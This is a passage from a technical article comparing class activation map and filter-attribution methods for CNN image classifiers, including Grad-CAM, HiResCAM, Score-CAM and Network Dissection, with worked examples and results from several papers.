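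Crowd workers also tended to see Grad-CAM's highlights as better placed. Draelos and Carin showed them the two maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, without naming the methods, and five workers answered each question. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight as more focused on the object in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. They chose HiResCAM's more often only for buses and potted plants. For most classes, the workers also found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and rounder.

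This follows from the formula. If a filter responds to fur, its feature map is high all over a dog, and Grad-CAM keeps that shape even if the score depended mainly on the fur around the face. The result looks like a good outline of the dog. The same expansion can mislead in medicine. Draelos and Carin show examples from a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

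### Two other ways of averaging

Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per filter but computes it as a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Its aim is to do justice to objects that occupy only a small part of a feature map, or that appear several times in one picture, where a plain mean can make the relevant filter look unimportant. With $T_k$ for the sum of all activations in feature map $k$, the usual implementation comes to

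$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \beta^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(G^k_{ij}), \qquad \beta^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + T_k\,G^k_{ij}}$$

with $\beta^k_{ij} = 0$ where the gradient is zero. In the worked example, both maps have $T_k = 4$. The filter weights are 0.37 and 0.33, and the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & 0.33 \\ 0.73 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom left cell is still as high as the top left one.

Grad-CAM++ derives the formula for $\beta$ from second and third derivatives of the score. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found serious errors in that derivation. The derivation starts from one equation per class but has far more unknowns, so no unique solution exists. It then treats the $\beta$ values as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating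 both sides and concluding $\alpha = 2x$.

The elaborate weights also make little difference in practice. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Lerma and Lucas found that $T_k\,G^k_{ij}$ is usually small compared with 2, so $\beta$ is close to one half. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53 for a sample image, and its values clustered around one half over 10,000 images. If every $\beta$ is one half, the filter weight is half the sum of the positive gradients. Rescaling removes the constant factor, so the method reduces to ordinary Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero, a variant that some software already computes under the name Grad-CAM.

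They checked this by multiplying each image by its map, feeding the result back to the network and comparing the probabilities of the correct class. Compared with Grad-CAM, the probability was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ and 1.16 times as high with positive-gradient Grad-CAM. When they took gradients of probabilities instead of logits, the factors were 1.27 and 1.25. The restriction to positive gradients therefore accounts for most of the gain. However, the test may favour this restriction because filter weights that are never negative produce broader maps, which leave more of the image visible.

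Lerma and Lucas also object that $\beta$ is numerically unstable. Over the 10,000 images it ranged from about −1.4 million to 559,000, because the denominator can come close to zero. After a ReLU, however, $T_k$ can't be negative, so the denominator gets close to zero only where the gradient is negative, and the formula discards those gradients. The instability can cause problems in networks whose activations can be negative.

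XGrad-CAM, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), weights each gradient by the activation at the same cell:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,G^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

Under this formula, a gradient at a cell where the filter did not respond does not affect the filter's weight. The formula is meant to satisfy two axioms. Conservation requires the attribution map to sum to the class score. Sensitivity requires each feature map's credit to equal the drop in that score from removing the feature map.

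In the worked example the weights are 0.5 and 1, which gives

$$0.5\,A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cells add up to 6, as conservation requires. The first filter receives a total credit of 2 and the second receives 4, which match the drops in score when each filter is removed. Grad-CAM credits 2 to each. XGrad-CAM's filter totals are therefore exactly right here, but its cell values are still wrong, since the bottom left is 1 instead of −2. HiResCAM gives the filters the same totals and also assigns the credit to the correct cells.

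With several dense layers, both axioms hold only approximately. A network of ReLU layers is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so its score equals the sum of all products $G^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$ plus a remainder that comes from the constants in the later layers. Removing a whole feature map usually switches some ReLUs, so the gradients computed before the removal no longer describe the network.

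### LayerCAM's positive location weights

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted usable maps from earlier layers, because the last layer's grid is too coarse to outline an object. An early filter for edges or textures responds to the object and to its surroundings alike, so one weight for its whole feature map highlights both. LayerCAM uses the gradient at each cell as a location weight, but only where it is positive:

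$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}(G^k) \odot A^k\right)$$

For feature maps without negative values, this amounts to applying a ReLU to each filter's products before adding them. In the worked example the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is also HiResCAM's map after its final ReLU. The two methods differ where filters disagree about one cell. HiResCAM leaves the cell blank if its net contribution is negative, whereas LayerCAM highlights it if at least one filter supported the class, even if others outweighed that filter.

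HiResCAM and LayerCAM both leave a cell blank if the score does not depend on it. *On Thin Ice* (2025) explains the output of an animal detector for aerial photographs. It uses both methods for their spatial precision, because the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden.

### A network blind to the bottom of the image

It is hard to tell whether averaging the gradient gives misleading maps for a trained network, because nobody knows which parts of a photograph the network used. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use the bottom of its input, so any highlight there must be an error of the method.

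They first proved a theorem about an untrained network, which has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one dense layer. All weights of the dense layer for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and the other weights are random, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. With $V > 20$ filters, Grad-CAM's expected value at a cell is at least

$$\frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2$$

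Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch that the cell covers. The bound depends on position only through the brightness of this patch, so for equally bright patches it is the same in the half that the network uses and the half that it ignores.

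The theorem is a modest result. Random filter weights are as often negative as positive, so the expected value at any cell is zero before the ReLU and becomes positive only because the ReLU removes the negative values. In a given untrained network, an ignored cell has about a 50% chance of being lit. The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single dense layer, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge as limitations.

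Their experiment therefore used a trained network, a version of VGG-16 without the last max pooling, so its final feature maps have 14×14 cells. In the first dense layer, they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. The cells in the upper five rows have receptive fields that extend far down the image, but none reaches the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels. These rows, which make up 24% of the image, cannot affect the network's output.

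The blind network, trained on ImageNet, had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top prediction was right for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. It still classified well, probably because the main object in an ImageNet photograph tends to be near the centre.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. They made each picture in the first set by combining two photographs, and generated the second set with an image model prompted for one animal stacked on top of another. For every map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the blind strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49 percent, and a correct map would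 score 0.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Four of these methods don't use gradients as weights. Score-CAM weights each filter by the score of the image after masking it with the filter's feature map. Ablation-CAM uses the drop in the score when the feature map is set to zero. Opti-CAM searches for the weights that keep the score of the masked image highest, and Eigen-CAM takes the main pattern in the activations regardless of the class. These methods also highlighted the blind strip, so better filter weights don't solve the problem. If a filter gets a positive weight because it responds to a fox's ears in the upper part of the image,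 the same weight also multiplies its response to the second fox's ears below.

Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM. This is expected, because filters with negative weights can cancel some of the activity in the blind strip in Grad-CAM, while Grad-CAM++ has only positive weights. The test is deliberately severe because it puts the same kind of animal in both places. If the bottom had shown an empty lawn, the filters for the animal would have had little to respond to there.

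This network has three dense layers, so HiResCAM's full guarantee does not cover it. HiResCAM's perfect score follows from the part of the guarantee that always holds. The masked cells can't affect the network's output, so their gradients are zero and HiResCAM leaves them blank. LayerCAM was not in the comparison, but it would have left the same cells blank.

HiResCAM instead left out pixels that can affect the score. After upscaling, its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, but only the lowest 24% cannot affect the score. The receptive fields of the upper cells extend into the other 37%. The error is probably smaller than that area suggests, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field tend to have little effect.

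### Averaging as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, place Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at two ends of a scale and propose a method in between. They write all gradients as one matrix $G$ with a row for each of the $N$ cells and a column for each filter. In the worked example, with the cells in reading order, this is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

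Any of the methods can then be described by a matrix $W$ of the same size, which holds the weight that each activation receives. HiResCAM uses $W = G$. Grad-CAM replaces every column by its mean:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top G$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Geometrically, this projects each column onto the uniform direction, the one in which all cells are equal. Grad-CAM thus assumes in advance that the importance of a filter is the same everywhere. For a small tumour in a brain scan this is a poor assumption, because the relevant gradients fill only a few cells and the average dilutes them.

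The alternative is to find the dominant direction in the gradients themselves. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

$$G = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern over the cells, each $v_i$ is a combination of filters, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues keep the first $k$ terms, with $k$ between one and three in their experiments, and use the resulting matrix as location weights. Keeping all the terms gives HiResCAM.

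In the worked example, keeping only the first term gives the map

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.79 & 0.05 \\ -1.89 & 0.83 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four signs are correct, including the negative one that Grad-CAM missed. But the dominant pattern comes mostly from the first filter, so the second filter's contributions shrink from 1 and 3 to 0.05 and 0.83. Truncation suppresses evidence that doesn't fit the main pattern, whether or not that evidence is noise.

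The paper's central proposition concerns small changes in the activations. If they change by $\Delta A$, the score changes by approximately $\langle G, \Delta A \rangle$, the sum of all products of corresponding entries. With fixed weights $W$, the total of the map before the ReLU changes by $\langle W, \Delta A \rangle$. The difference between the two is at most

$$\lVert G - W \rVert_F \; \lVert \Delta A \rVert_F$$

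where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A standard theorem says that the first $k$ terms of the decomposition come closer to $G$ than any other matrix of rank $k$, that is, any matrix made of $k$ such patterns. Grad-CAM's matrix has rank one, so its bound can never be lower than that of the one-term version. In the example, the distance to $G$ is 2.45 for Grad-CAM, 1.33 for one term and 0 for HiResCAM.

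The bound describes the worst case over all changes of a given size, but Grad-CAM can be the better choice for a particular change. For example, if the first feature map rises by 0.1 at every cell, the score rises by 0.2. Grad-CAM's weights predict this exactly, while the one-term weights predict 0.23. The mean gradient is the right weight for a filter that changes uniformly, but it doesn't show where in the map the filter mattered.

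HiResCAM is the best method by this criterion because its error is zero. The proposition therefore counts against averaging, but it doesn't support truncation, which has to be justified by experiments. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that a small $k$ makes the maps more concentrated but reduces accuracy. On real images, the first term held only 30–35% of the sum of squared gradients, and the first five terms held 63–69%.

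### Where the methods coincide

When global average pooling and a linear classifier directly follow the chosen feature maps, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the low-rank method give the same map. Every gradient of filter $k$ is then $w^c_k / N$, so the gradient matrix becomes

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\,(w^c)^\top$$

When each filter's gradient is the same at every location, averaging it over the map changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result. XGrad-CAM agrees with them because a weighted mean of equal numbers is that number. The gradient matrix also has rank one, with a pattern that is uniform across locations, so one term of its decomposition reproduces the whole matrix. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM give different results because they ignore every filter with a negative weight.

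Averaging the gradient and keeping it at each location therefore give the same result for the last layer of a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet. The choice matters for networks that flatten their feature maps and for earlier layers.

### Single-layer results on brain scans and photographs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods on 859 brain MRI slices with outlined tumours and 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used two sizes of EfficientNet, and the one for brain scans classified 97.90% of its test slices correctly. The table gives results for only the deepest convolutional layer. Lift is the share of a map's total that falls on the target, divided by the share of the image that the target covers, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. The pointing game measures how often the highest point of the map lies on the target.

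| Method | MRI: lift (median) | MRI: pointing game (%) | Photographs: lift (median) | Photographs: pointing game (%) | Photographs: IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank weights | 2.19 | 25.84 | 1.72 | 91.15 | 29.01 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.38 | 1.63 | 91.36 | 34.81 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.63 | 1.40 | 88.22 | 42.75 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.73 | 1.37 | 84.80 | 39.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.91 | 1.53 | 89.01 | 37.75 |
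| XGrad-CAM | 0.65 | 7.22 | 1.14 | 61.31 | 14.98 |

On the brain scans, keeping the gradient at each location raised the lift from 1.65 to 2.02, and truncation raised it further to 2.19. Truncation mainly concentrates the map around its existing peak and barely moves that peak. In the pointing game, the low-rank weights and HiResCAM differed by four of the 859 slices, and on the photographs HiResCAM was ahead by three images. The larger improvements in the paper come from combining two layers.

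The order reverses on the overlap scores, where Grad-CAM++ comes first because its maps are broad. An annotated object covers 44% of a photograph on average, so a broad map overlaps more of it than a concentrated one does. Draelos and Carin also found that broad maps scored higher in their comparison.

A further test separated the two parts of the low-rank method. Using only the filter combination $v_1$ as filter weights gave a lift of 1.87 on the brain scans. Adding the spatial pattern $u_1$ raised it to 2.19, so the spatial part accounts for 59% of the gain over Grad-CAM. Using $v_1$ alone also requires correcting its sign. The decomposition fixes $u_1$ and $v_1$ only up to a shared change of sign, which cancels in the product $u_1 v_1^\top$ but not in $v_1$ alone. On every brain scan, the software returned $v_1$ with the sign opposite to the mean gradient. Without the correction, the ReLU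 kept the wrong part of the map and the lift fell to 0.02.

EfficientNet normally ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the low-rank method would give the same result on the feature maps that enter the pooling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead took the output of the last convolution before the activation function, Swish, was applied. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that lets small negative values through. Its slope varies with the activation, which is probably the main reason the gradients differed between cells. Part of Grad-CAM's deficit may therefore disappear if one takes the maps after Swish.

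The same choice explains XGrad-CAM's poor result. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a feature map, which can be close to zero when some activations are negative, and the filter weight then becomes very large. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report the result but do not treat it as evidence against XGrad-CAM in ReLU networks, for which *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* derived the method. LayerCAM was also at a disadvantage, because its rule is meant for shallower layers than the one tested.

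## Identifying the filters that carried a decision

A class activation map shows where the evidence for a class was but not which filters it came from, because each cell's value is a sum over all the filters, of which the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048. Summing one filter's terms over all the cells gives that filter's share of the score.

### Weight, activation and contribution

The contribution of filter $k$ to a class score is

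$$C_k = \sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM's filter weight $\alpha_k$ is the mean of the gradients alone. It measures how much the score would change if the filter responded more strongly, so it can be large even for a filter that does not respond to the image and therefore contributes nothing. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow from neuroscience the idea that a cell's contribution depends both on what excites it and on what it acts on. For a filter, activations capture only the first of these, so gradients are needed for the second.

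If global average pooling and a linear classifier follow the layer, a filter's contribution is its classifier weight times its mean activation. Suppose that a network with four filters labels a photograph "fox", with "dog" in second place:

| Filter responds to | Weight for fox | Mean activation | Contribution to fox | Contribution to dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
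| Fur | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | −0.2 | 10 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The scores are 8 for fox and 7 for dog. The snow filter has the largest weight, but there is no snow in the picture. The grass filter responds most strongly, but it lowers the fox score. The fur filter contributes most to the fox score but just as much to the dog score, so it explains the high fox score but not the network's preference for "fox". The ears filter accounts for that preference. An explanation of a choice between classes should therefore rank filters by their contributions to the difference between the scores, which Finer-CAM also uses as the target for its maps.

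When the gradient varies over a feature map, Grad-CAM's weight also gives the wrong total for the filter. With $T_k$ for the sum of the activations and $Z$ for the number of cells,

$$C_k = \alpha_k T_k + Z \cdot \text{cov}(G^k, A^k)$$

where the covariance is positive if the filter responds mostly where its gradient is high. Grad-CAM's map contains only the first term. In the earlier 2×2 example, the second filter contributed 4 to the score, and Grad-CAM credited it with 2.

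### Gradient saturation

Gradient times activation fails when a filter has already had its full effect and the score no longer responds to it, a problem called gradient saturation. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat, the gradient on the flat part is zero. The computed contribution is therefore also zero, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 without the filter. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attributes saturation to the flat ends of the sigmoid function and to the region where a ReLU outputs zero.

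Score-CAM also gives an example of "false confidence". The experiment used each of three feature maps from one photograph as a mask and measured how much the target score rose when only the region highlighted by that map was visible. The map on the animal's head had the highest gradient weight, 0.035, but showing only the head raised the score least. The comparison is not quite fair to the gradient, because a filter's contribution depends on both its weight and the strength of its response, and the masks discard that strength.

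Saturation can't affect the last layer of a ResNet if the target is the logit, since the path from the feature maps to the score is linear. It matters for VGG-16, for earlier layers, and for maps that target the probability instead of the logit.

### Ablation-CAM: removing the filter

Ablation-CAM avoids gradients by setting one feature map to zero, running the rest of the network again and recording the drop in the score. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, write its filter weight as

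$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}$$

where $y_{-k}$ is the score without filter $k$. In the saturated example above, the weight is 1, as it should be. With a linear classifier, the drop equals $C_k$ exactly, so the ranking is the same as before and the extra computation gains nothing.

The drop is a sound way to rank filters, but it is an odd weight for a map because it already includes the filter's activation. Ablation-CAM then multiplies it by the feature map, so strong responses count twice. In the fox example, the weights are 0, 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. Multiplying them by the mean activations gives 0, 2.25, 4 and −2.5. The ears filter therefore contributes most to the map, and the grass filter counts for more in magnitude than the fur filter, even though the fur filter's actual contribution is three times as large. Dividing each weight by $T_k$ would remove the double counting and, with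 a linear classifier, restore the CAM map up to a constant factor.

This may be one reason why direct measurement does not always give better maps. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three networks with linear classifiers by showing each network only the highlighted part of the image. The networks' confidence fell by 19% on average with Ablation-CAM and by 15% with Grad-CAM.

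### Score-CAM: masking the image

Score-CAM tests the filter's region of the image instead of the filter. Wang and colleagues enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by interpolation, rescale it to values between 0 and 1, and multiply the image by it, so that only the places where the filter responded stay visible. The network then scores this masked image. If $S_k$ is the class score of the image masked with filter $k$'s map, minus the score of a baseline image, the filter weight is

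$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_m e^{S_m}}$$

The baseline has no effect on this weight, because a constant subtracted from every $S_k$ cancels in the fraction. The weight does depend strongly on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. A lead of 3 in logits makes one weight about 20 times as large as another, whereas probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits the ratio between any two weights to about 2.7.

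All the weights are positive, so no filter can count against the class. If a filter for fur and a filter for collars respond at the same place, their masks uncover the same part of the animal and get the same score, even if the classifier uses the collar as evidence against "fox". Faint and strong responses with the same shape also produce the same mask. Score-CAM therefore measures whether the region where a filter responded is enough to produce the class. This may be useful for a heatmap, but it is weak evidence about the filter itself.

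### Filters that act together

Removing one filter at a time gives misleading results when the effect of one filter depends on another. For example, two filters with activations $a = b = 1$ could belong to either of two networks. In the first, $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, so either filter is enough to produce the full score. In the second, $y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, so both are necessary. Both networks give a score of 1.

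| Credit to each filter | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when removed alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either of two filters is enough to produce the score, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If both are necessary, each gets credit for the whole score, so the credits add up to twice the score. Ablation-CAM has both problems, and Jung and Oh point out that its weights generally don't add up to the score.

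Cai estimated Shapley values for the cells of the grid, and Jung and Oh apply the same idea to the filters. They start with every feature map set to zero, restore the maps one by one, and average how much each map adds to the score over the possible orders. In the first network, a filter adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average is 0.5. The values always add up to the full score minus the score with every map at zero.

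An exact calculation is impossible for hundreds of filters, so Jung and Oh sample random orders of them. On PASCAL VOC, when VGG-16 was given only the highlighted part of an image instead of the whole, its confidence fell by an average of 22.9% with one order, 17.5% with ten and 16.7% with a hundred. On ImageNet, the number of orders hardly mattered.

Their faster method, LIFT-CAM, needs only one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which replaces the local slope of each ReLU with its average slope between a reference input, here all zeros, and the actual input. In the network where either filter is enough, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the reference to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The average slope is 0.5 instead of 0, so each filter gets a credit of 0.5. The rule also gives the right answer for the second network. The credits are approximate when there are several layers of ReLUs,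 but Jung and Oh prove that they are exact for a linear classifier. Like Ablation-CAM, LIFT-CAM then multiplies each filter's credit by its feature map, which counts the activation twice.

Khadka and colleagues look for a set of filters instead of assigning credit to each one. The network must still predict the same class when all feature maps outside the set are zero, and removing any single filter from the set must change the prediction. Finding the smallest such set is computationally intractable, so they borrow a search from software debugging. It splits the filters into two halves and discards a half if the prediction stays the same without it. If it can't discard either half, it tries smaller groups, down to single filters. In their illustration with eight filters, the search ends with filters 2 and 4. Other sets may also meet both conditions, but the search returns only one.

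For networks with linear classifiers, the procedure tests each filter only once, on the grounds that the filters don't interact, and the guarantee is claimed to still hold. It fails, however, when three filters contribute 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1. Removing either the first or the second filter would reduce the lead to −1, so the procedure keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either remaining filter would now be enough alone, so the set is larger than necessary. The filters contribute to the scores independently, but whether one is necessary for the prediction still depends on the others.

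### What direct measurement costs

Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM need a forward pass for every filter, which means 512 passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM roughly eight times slower than gradient-based methods, so they left it out of their main comparison.

The gap was much larger in other comparisons. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Cai reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours and Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, a factor of at least 64. Khadka and colleagues measured a factor of 69 for networks with linear classifiers and 110 for VGG networks. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports an average of 3.378 seconds per map for Score-CAM and 0.023 seconds for Grad-CAM, a factor of 147. The factor probably varies with the hardware and with how many masked images each implementation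 processes at once.

Ablation-CAM could in principle need less computation than Score-CAM, because the layers before the removed feature map need to run only once. However, Khadka and colleagues measured almost equal running times for the two methods. A second or two is no obstacle for one photograph, but it matters when auditing which filters are important across thousands of images.

### How many filters carry a class

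Melander and colleagues computed the contribution of every filter in selected blocks of ResNet-50 to the top class score, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to reduce the effect of saturation. In every block they examined, the contributions were concentrated on fewer filters than the activations were, and the concentration increased with depth. Many filters therefore respond to an image without affecting the score much.

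They also separated each filter's positive and negative contributions before adding up the cells. In early layers, the two were strongly correlated, so a filter that raised the score at some cells lowered it about as much at others. Ranking filters by net contribution can therefore hide much of what an early filter does. The correlation weakened in later layers.

Removal experiments support the same conclusion. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which has 512 filters. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced the accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The opposite test kept only the 20 most important filters for "ski resort". The network still recognised ski resorts well, but its accuracy over all classes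 fell to 2.1%.

No single filter matters much to the network's overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one filter from a classifier of 365 kinds of places lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell more for particular classes, so an experiment that records only overall accuracy would miss most of what the filter does.

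In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped between the maps for an image's two most likely classes. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's median overlap was significantly below 50% for DenseNet-201 but not for ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. To find out why DenseNet was different, they counted the active filters in the layer they had used, defining a filter as active if its mean activation exceeded 0.001. The DenseNet layer averaged fewer than 20 active filters per class, while the other networks' layers averaged several hundred. They concluded that DenseNet uses a compact and selective set of features for each class.

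The count doesn't support that conclusion well. It comes from the last convolution of DenseNet-201, which outputs only 32 feature maps, so up to 20 active filters may be more than half of them. In the normalisation layer just before the global pooling, the typical count was about 1,050 of 1,920 maps, a similar share. The contrast between "fewer than 20" and "several hundred" therefore largely reflects how many maps each layer has. The 32 maps are also a small fraction of the 1,920 that the classifier uses, so an activation map computed from them leaves out most of the evidence. An active filter may also contribute nothing, as the fox example showed.

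The choice of layer does matter for their overlap test. At the normalisation layer, Grad-CAM no longer passed it for DenseNet either. The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, CASE, passed for both layers and for all four networks. It removes from the gradient $g_c$ of the target class whatever points in the same direction as the mean gradient $\bar{g}$ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it:

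$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \frac{\langle g_c, \bar{g} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2}\, \bar{g}$$

Finer-CAM subtracts a fixed fraction of the rivals' gradients, while CASE calculates how much to subtract from the gradients themselves. This calculation ignores activations, so even filters that are inactive on an image affect it. In the fox example, if the dog is the only rival and has weights of 1, 2, 0.25 and −0.1, CASE subtracts 1.8 times the dog's gradient, mostly because both classes have positive weights for snow and fur. The fur filter, which contributed equally to both classes, then gets a contribution of −4.8. Without the snow filter, which had no effect on this photograph, CASE would subtract only about 1.02 times the dog's gradient, and the fur filter's contribution would be close to zero.

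### Naming a filter

A ranking gives only the numbers of the filters. To describe what a filter responds to, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare its feature maps with a large collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, parts and scenes, 1,197 concepts in all. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of cells.
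2. Enlarge each of the filter's feature maps to the size of the labelled image.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map is above that level.
4. For each concept, compute the overlap between the marks and the labelled regions as intersection over union, with both areas summed over the dataset.

The filter gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 4%. One filter in a network trained to classify places detected table lamps. Early layers of such networks contained mostly colour and texture detectors, and the last convolutional layer contained more object and part detectors.

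Bau and colleagues tested the automatic names by showing raters the image patches that activated each filter most strongly and asking whether the name described them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages exclude filters for which the raters had not agreed on any interpretation, about a quarter of those in the last layer.

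*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds that the evidence for matching filters to concepts is weaker than the claims based on it. Even the best examples in *Network Dissection* overlap with their concept by at most 30%, only a small fraction of the filters in a ResNet exceed 4%, and about three quarters of the concepts match no filter. The threshold partly explains these results. A filter marks only about 0.5% of the total area, so even a perfect detector for a concept that covers 5% of the area would reach an overlap of about 10%. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that a filter's name is wrong, but an overlap just above 4% is poor evidence that it is right.

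The second objection, which is more serious for explaining a decision, is that a filter's name describes what activates it but not how the network uses it. A filter named "snow" may contribute nothing to the "ski resort" score, or may lower the score of some other class.

Concept Relevance Propagation, a method from 2023, produces a separate heatmap for each filter, showing which pixels affected the class score through that filter. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions, down to the pixels. Concept Relevance Propagation does the same but passes only the chosen filter's share on towards the image. To illustrate what a filter stands for, the method selects example images in which the filter contributed most to a prediction, rather than those in which it was most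 active. The two selections differ if the filter responds strongly to something the network doesn't use.

Melander and colleagues do something similar with gradients. They compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, counting only the paths that pass through a chosen group of filters, and multiply it by the pixel values. One group that tracked the class "violin" picked out shiny wood in images of several classes, and another picked out hands. Both features help to recognise a violin in a photograph, but neither group is a violin detector.

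### Whether one filter has one meaning

Naming a filter assumes that it stands for one thing. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, challenges this for the last layers of four networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Shu ran a single filter's response backward through the network to produce a picture, using small trained corrections to rescale the signal between stages. Each picture showed the whole scene rather than an isolated part such as an ear or a wheel, and the pictures differed in texture, colour and emphasis.

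Shu then combined the pictures of all filters, weighted by the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The filters with positive weights together showed both the object and the background, and so did those with negative weights. Only their sum was concentrated on the object. Shu explains this by writing the picture of filter $k$ as $c_k B + \delta_k$, where $B$ is the scene that all filters share and $\delta_k$ is what is specific to this one. The weighted sum is then

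$$\Big(\sum_k w_k c_k\Big) B + \sum_k w_k \delta_k$$

If the positive and negative weights nearly balance, the filters' shared response to the scene cancels and their responses to specific parts remain. On this account, the evidence for a class lies in the combination of filters, so looking at only the top few is misleading.

The result depends partly on the method. Shu trained the corrections so that the pictures of all filters would add up to the original photograph, which may favour pictures that contain the whole scene. A deep filter is also expected to depend on the whole image, because its receptive field covers it. Such a filter can still respond only when the image contains a dog.

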